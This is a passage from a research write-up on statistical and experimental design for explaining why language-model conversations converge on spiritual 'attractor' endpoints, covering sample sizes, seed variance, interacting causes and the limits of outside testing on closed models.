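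Neither check covers long conversations, so the most relevant control is a 30-turn conversation with a task, such as planning a trip. If the changed model can still plan the trip but no longer reaches the endpoint, loss of ability probably doesn't explain the change.

### How many conversations, and how many models

Suppose an unchanged model reaches its endpoint in 90% of conversations, and we want to detect a drop to 70%. For two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of conversations per group is

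n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

1. The average rate is 0.8, so the first term is 1.96 × √0.32 = 1.109.
2. The second term is 0.84 × √(0.09 + 0.21) = 0.460.
3. Their sum squared is about 2.46. Dividing by 0.2² = 0.04 gives 61.5, so each group needs 62 conversations.

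Distinguishing a rate of 90% from one of 80% takes about 199 conversations per group. With only five per group, a standard exact test gives a significant result only for extreme differences, such as 5 of 5 against 1 of 5, or 4 of 5 against 0 of 5.

These numbers are enough to support a claim about two trained models. But a claim about a corpus or an architecture covers every model that researchers could train that way, and 62 conversations with one model all come from a single training run. If that run happened to produce an unusually spiritual model, more conversations would measure its behaviour more precisely but wouldn't show that it was unusual.

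Suppose the average endpoint rate is 80%, and models trained with different seeds vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the estimated average is then √(0.1²/k + 0.16/(km)), where k is the number of training runs and m is the number of conversations with each:

| Training runs | Conversations with each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 11 points |
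| 1 | 10,000 | 10 points |
| 5 | 12 | 7 points |
| 5 | 62 | 5 points |

Sixty conversations spread over five models are more informative than 10,000 with one. Assuming a spread of 10 points between training runs, each group would need about six or seven runs to detect a 20-point difference with the usual statistical power. The assumed spread is a guess, and a pilot study would have to measure the real one.

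*Story Imprinting* handles this well. It ran 720 test conversations per model with rude users and 720 with polite ones, but based its error bars on four separately fine-tuned models rather than on individual conversations. Kong and colleagues similarly treated blocks of text from a single run as related.

Results from a single trained model can vary a lot. In the list of compression factors under *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, one checkpoint appears four times, and its values include both the lowest (17) and the highest (54) for the supervised 32-billion-parameter copies of OLMo. If all four entries come from identical settings, one set of conversations can't reliably characterise even that checkpoint.

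### When causes depend on each other

Suppose a conversation reaches bliss only if the model has learned a spiritual tendency and can also copy earlier text. Removing either one would then prevent this outcome, so two research groups could each remove a different one and mistakenly conclude that it was the sole cause.

The table compares this case with two others, using invented endpoint rates. The last column gives the interaction, which is the rate with both causes, minus the rate for each cause alone, plus the rate with neither.

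| How the causes combine | Both | Tendency only | Copying only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | +80 |
| Each adds separately | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Either is enough | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | −80 |

When both causes are necessary, removing either one lowers the rate by the full 80 points, so each appears to account for the whole effect. When either cause is enough by itself, removing only one changes nothing, so neither appears to have an effect. We can distinguish these cases only by testing all four combinations of the two causes.

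One rule that can still divide the 80 points is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each cause adds over every order in which we could introduce the causes. It gives each cause 40 points in all three rows, although the rows describe different mechanisms. A statement such as "training text explains half of the convergence" therefore means little without an account of how the causes combine.

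Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many training runs as detecting an average effect of one factor of the same size, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large in the same two-by-two design. The factorial experiment above could detect a large interaction, like the 80 points here, but might miss one of 20 points.

Some of these explanations probably interact. Lu and colleagues suggest that the assistant character mainly builds on helpful human characters already in the base model. If so, the effect of post-training depends on which characters the training text provided. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* disabled both components together, and the models consistently did worst on sequences with a pattern. To tell whether the components depend on each other, we would have to compare the drop in performance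 from disabling both with the sum of the drops from disabling each alone.

### Results that would count against each explanation

For each explanation, one result would be especially damaging:

- **Feedback:** A program replaces all earlier messages with neutral text of the same length before every turn, and the model still becomes ecstatic at the usual turn and the usual rate.
- **Training text:** Models trained without a genre, in pretraining or post-training, reach its endpoint as often as before. The researchers would need to confirm that the filter worked, for example by showing that these models predict held-out passages of the genre much less well.
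- **Attention:** Models without attention loop and converge as often as transformers trained on the same text. Failing that, disabling induction heads has no more effect on conversations than disabling random heads, even though it clearly reduces copying of random tokens.
- **Optimisation:** Post-training recipes with opposite rewards lead to the same endpoint at the same rate, and so does the base model when it continues the same opening. The separate claim that training drives networks towards one solution would suffer if new seeds with the same recipe led to unrelated endpoints.

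Each result is evidence that a cause isn't necessary for that particular endpoint. For instance, a state-space model that loops would show that loops can occur without attention, but attention could still produce the loops in transformers.

#### What outsiders can't test on closed models

Nobody outside Anthropic can run most of these experiments on Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can't filter its training text, retrain it with a new seed, run its base model or disable its attention heads. They also can't compare its post-training stages the way the MATS researcher compared OLMo's.

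Researchers outside the company that makes a model can change whatever the model reads, for as long as the company keeps it available. They can vary the openings, insert disturbances, rewrite old messages and replace a partner with a recording. Some companies also sell fine-tuning. *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's ordinary service, so outsiders can sometimes add a genre to a closed model's training, though they can't remove one.

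If an open model reached the same endpoint, researchers could use it in place of Claude in the other experiments. But the two models might get there for different reasons, so the results would only suggest a hypothesis about Claude, which Anthropic could test on its own saved copies.
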